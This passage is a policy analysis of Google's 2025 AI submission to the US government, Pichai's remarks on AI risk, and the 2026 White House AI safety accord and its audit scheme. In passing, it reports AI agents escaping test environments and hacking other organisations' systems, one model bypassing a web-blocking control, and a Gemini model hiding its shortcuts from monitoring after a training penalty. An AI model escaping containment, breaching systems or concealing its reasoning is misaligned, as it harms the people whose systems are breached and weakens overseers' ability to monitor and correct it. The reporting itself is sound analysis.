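Google's most original proposal was "home government" testing. A developer whose model had capabilities critical to national security would work with its own government on a narrow set of scientific tests. Under what Google called "test once, run everywhere", other countries would accept the results and let the model into their markets without government tests of their own.

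The arrangement would spare developers from repeating the same test in dozens of countries, and spare small countries from finding their own weapons experts. It would also give developers some reason to take a voluntary test, since those that refused would presumably face separate tests abroad.

But other governments would have to trust American officials to be strict with American companies while the White House was promising those companies "dominance". Google did not say what should happen if a model failed a test. The US government had no general power to stop a model's release, and a foreign government that had agreed to rely on American tests might have no findings of its own to act on. The proposal would have helped Google most in places such as the EU, where it faced the strictest rules.

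The administration adopted the domestic half of this almost entirely. In the Action Plan, it told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". It also promised work on the science of evaluation, on interpretability (understanding how a model produces its answers) and on controlling AI systems. But the Plan included nothing about countries accepting one another's tests. The administration did promise to use American influence in international bodies to oppose "burdensome regulations", as Google had wanted.

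### Did the submission make a difference?

Google got much of what it asked for on energy and exports. It had called a lack of new electricity supply the "core constraint" on AI infrastructure and asked for faster permits and a better grid. The administration promised in the Action Plan to exempt many data centres from lengthy environmental reviews, open federal land to them and upgrade the grid.

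Google had also complained about the AI Diffusion rule, a Biden regulation that limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. Google, one of the largest American cloud companies, said the rule put "disproportionate burdens" on those companies. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Action Plan then called for a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) invited comments on it until 28 November. But the administration also wanted tighter enforcement of the remaining chip controls and new controls on parts for chipmaking equipment.

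Other companies made similar requests, so none of this shows that Google's submission persuaded anyone. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google submits AI policy suggestions to the White House* (2025), OpenAI also asked for relief from state laws and for the right to train on copyrighted works. Meta wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training was fair use, a bolder request than any of Google's. Several companies asked for faster permits. Nvidia had publicly attacked the Diffusion rule since January, and the Commerce Department dropped it two days before the deadline by which Google had promised to send its detailed objections.

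The administration had also decided a good deal before anyone replied. Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI order, and he had asked for ideas about removing burdens on industry. If a company then suggested removing burdens and the government removed some, it may have been doing what it had already planned.

Most of Google's requests that did not fit Trump's agenda failed. Google asked for continued funding of basic research, but Korpan, writing in the Brookings Institution collection *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan*, accused the administration of "gutting" the National Science Foundation while giving it new duties under the Plan. Google wanted agencies to make it easier to recruit foreign experts, but in September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire such experts. Google also asked the Patent Office to keep hearing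 challenges to patents it had granted by mistake, but in 2025 the office began turning away many more challenges.

This pattern suggests that the requests Google won were mostly for things the administration already wanted to do. It doesn't rule out influence on the details or through private meetings that left no public record. The submission may also have helped in a smaller way, by giving officials who already favoured preemption or faster permits another large company to cite in support.

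## Pichai's statements on AI risk and the September 2026 safety accord

A month before Google filed its March 2025 submission, Pichai spoke at an AI summit in Paris, the third in a series of international meetings that had begun in Britain in 2023 with a focus on safety. In *The AI Action Summit* (2025), the transcript Google published, he called AI "a once in a lifetime technology" and said, "The biggest risk could be missing out." According to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), that was the mood of the whole event.

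Pichai could have meant the line as a message to the new administration. The next day, Vice President Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. But Pichai had ended his 2020 article calling for regulation with almost the same thought. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, also pushed for faster progress in Paris, and he had much less reason to please Trump.

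Pichai cited problems including inaccurate answers, deepfakes and AI's wider effects on society, and he called for unified regulatory frameworks across borders, according to Business Today's *Paris AI Summit* (2025). The IEEE Computer Society reported that he warned of an "AI divide" and saw a critical role for public policy. Most of this repeated what he had said in 2020, when he wanted the US and Europe to align their rules.

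He was blunter about catastrophe in June 2025, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Pichai gave no number but called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". He said he was optimistic because the worse the danger looked, the more people would cooperate to prevent it. That only works if people notice the danger early enough and competing companies can then agree on what to do.

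In November 2025 Pichai told the BBC that people should not "blindly trust" what AI tools tell them. He also admitted to a tension between developing AI quickly and building in protections. At the end of that month he discussed state AI laws on Fox News, while Republicans in Congress were trying to add preemption of those laws to the defence bill. He said state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills and asked how companies could cope with so many different rules and still compete with China.

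This supported the preemption that Google had requested in March. The comparison with China is weaker than it sounds, because most state bills never become law and Chinese developers must register their chatbots with the government before offering them to the public.

Pichai was still mostly optimistic about AI when the summit series reached New Delhi in February 2026. Google titled the transcript of his remarks there with his own words, *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* (2026).

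### The weapons and surveillance pledges

On 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris speech, Google removed from its AI principles its promises not to design or deploy AI for weapons meant to hurt people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai had published those promises in 2018, after the staff protests over Project Maven.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in a post. They wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. They also wrote that companies and governments with the same values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The post did not mention the old promises, and a spokesperson who was asked about the change referred to the post, according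 to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), an AFP report.

The new version still commits Google to human oversight and to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Human Rights Watch objected that the company had abandoned limits it had set for itself, and that this showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for law. I think Human Rights Watch is right about what Google lost. Under the ban on weapons, outsiders only had to check whether a product was a weapon, which is much easier than checking whether Google's oversight of a military product is adequate.

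 Google's promise now depends mostly on its own judgement.

The change came two weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration, but the timing alone does not show that the administration caused it. Google's rivals had already moved in the same direction under Biden. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies that November. Google had won a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2022. It therefore had commercial reasons to drop the pledges whoever was president, though Trump's arrival probably made doing so less awkward. The old pledges would have made it harder for Google to sign the classified Pentagon agreement of April 2026.

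### What Pichai signed

By late September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, the administration was under pressure over AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

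On 29 September Trump hosted the companies' leaders for lunch at the White House, and they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. Trump signed the accord himself, as did Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for OpenAI.

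The accord sets out four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier AI models. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes them at length:

1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
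2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

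If a model under test tries to escape its sealed environment and reach the internet, the controls should detect the attempt. The internal team should confirm that the alarm worked and that somebody closed the gap, and the outside auditor should test the whole arrangement. If managers ignored the problem in a hurry to release the model, the directors would hear about it from other people.

The problem is the phrase "operating as intended", because each company decides what its controls are intended to do. An auditor could truthfully report that weak controls met this standard. The four steps also don't include publishing the auditor's findings or showing them to the government.

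The accord has no legal force. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson called it "a statement of principles", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The signatories left room for legislation, writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps", but they gave no date and did not say what would make it necessary.

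### Pichai's comparison with financial controls

Pichai told reporters that day that the moment was "historic and consequential" and that the companies had to address the risks. He added that "the president has asked us as an industry to step up", according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). Pichai thus credited Trump with the initiative, but by Zuckerberg's account the company leaders had drafted the list of principles themselves. Trump was also asking little of the companies, since he had promised that morning never to "stifle" the technology.

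Pichai also said the companies were adopting processes similar to the financial controls at large corporations. IANS paraphrased this remark, so his exact words may have been more qualified.

The structure is very similar to that of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act requires managers of public companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting. At larger companies, an outside auditor also examines those controls, and an independent board committee hires and supervises the auditor. Alphabet has worked under these rules since it was founded, so Pichai knows the system well.

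But financial controls work partly because of features the accord lacks. Companies have to follow common accounting rules, which give auditors a standard to check against. A federal oversight board inspects the audit firms. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. If Pichai's comparison is good, it also supports passing the legislation that the signatories put off.

The lack of oversight of auditors worries people in the business. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, asked who would audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from an accreditation requirement, but the question is fair. There has been some progress on common standards. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, mentions an auditing framework that the startup AIUC released in 2025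 with input from AI companies. The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

### The accord and the 2023 commitments

The companies' 2023 commitments to Biden were broader. They included sharing risk information with governments, protecting model weights, marking AI-generated media and publishing a model's limits, none of which is among the accord's four steps. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026. xAI was the only new signatory, as Nvidia had joined the earlier commitments in a second round in September 2023.

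The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments on how a company supervises itself. The earlier commitments had no equivalent of the board committee, and their outside testers were supposed to examine models, not the company's whole system of controls. They also focused on testing models before release, whereas the accord covers training too. This is an improvement because some of the recent harm came from the testing itself, which a promise to test before release would not have prevented. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

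Trump had returned to voluntary measures by June 2026, when he signed an executive order on the security of frontier models and early government access to them. The law firm Skadden saw the order as a continuation of Biden's approach, with more emphasis on cybersecurity and national security (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

 

### Supporters and critics

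David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that Sacks was treating the job as finished. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord more modestly, saying he thought it balanced regulation against the freedom companies need to innovate and to make their models safer.

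Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing". He cited the hacking incidents and expected the consequences to grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. He argued that developers were making unsafe decisions while the public bore the consequences.

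Trump answered such criticism by saying that the companies had every reason to be careful because their own businesses were at stake. Pascal's argument is stronger. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim bears the first loss, and the developer pays only if a court or regulator forces it to. OpenAI does now face a class action over its model's breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, but that pressure comes from the law, not the accord.

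Amodei had just signed the accord but sounded less satisfied than the other executives. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as saying that the technology had "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion". He had been calling for slower development, but none of the accord's four steps commits a company to slow down. The accord therefore did not require Pichai to change his position from 2023, when he declined to commit Google to a pause.

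According to the same report, the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. Deutscher added that the leading developers had internal controls before they signed, but that these did not always work. The model that broke into Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. A second team and an outside auditor might catch failures like that, so the later steps probably matter more than the first.

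The board committee may be the biggest change for Google. In 2024 Trillium Asset Management, a shareholder, proposed writing oversight of AI into the charter of Alphabet's audit committee. The board recommended voting against the proposal, and it failed.

### What has happened since

At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence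 Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

This may be the committee Trump had in mind, but he gave it a different job. He said it would coordinate federal policy so that America "continues to lead the World", and would consult the public and the companies. Ferguson's membership could still matter, because the Federal Trade Commission can take companies to court for deceiving consumers and has treated broken public promises as deception in privacy cases. It might try the same with a company that signed the accord and ignored it.

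In October, Google described its safety work on a new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, it had accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The model then discussed shortcuts openly much less often, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring when Google tried to tempt it to.

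The accord's first step calls for this kind of monitoring, and Google was unusually open about a mistake. But Google published the account only two weeks after Pichai signed, so it must have done most of the work before he signed. The account is better evidence that Google already monitored its models in training than that the accord changed anything.

The companies set their first deadlines at a meeting with the task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, Google and the other five are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a plan for the technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

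In that statement, the White House described the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety". That is broader than the accord, which only requires the auditor to assess whether the company's controls work. The companies have not said which description their contracts will follow. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Google could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the audit took place months later.
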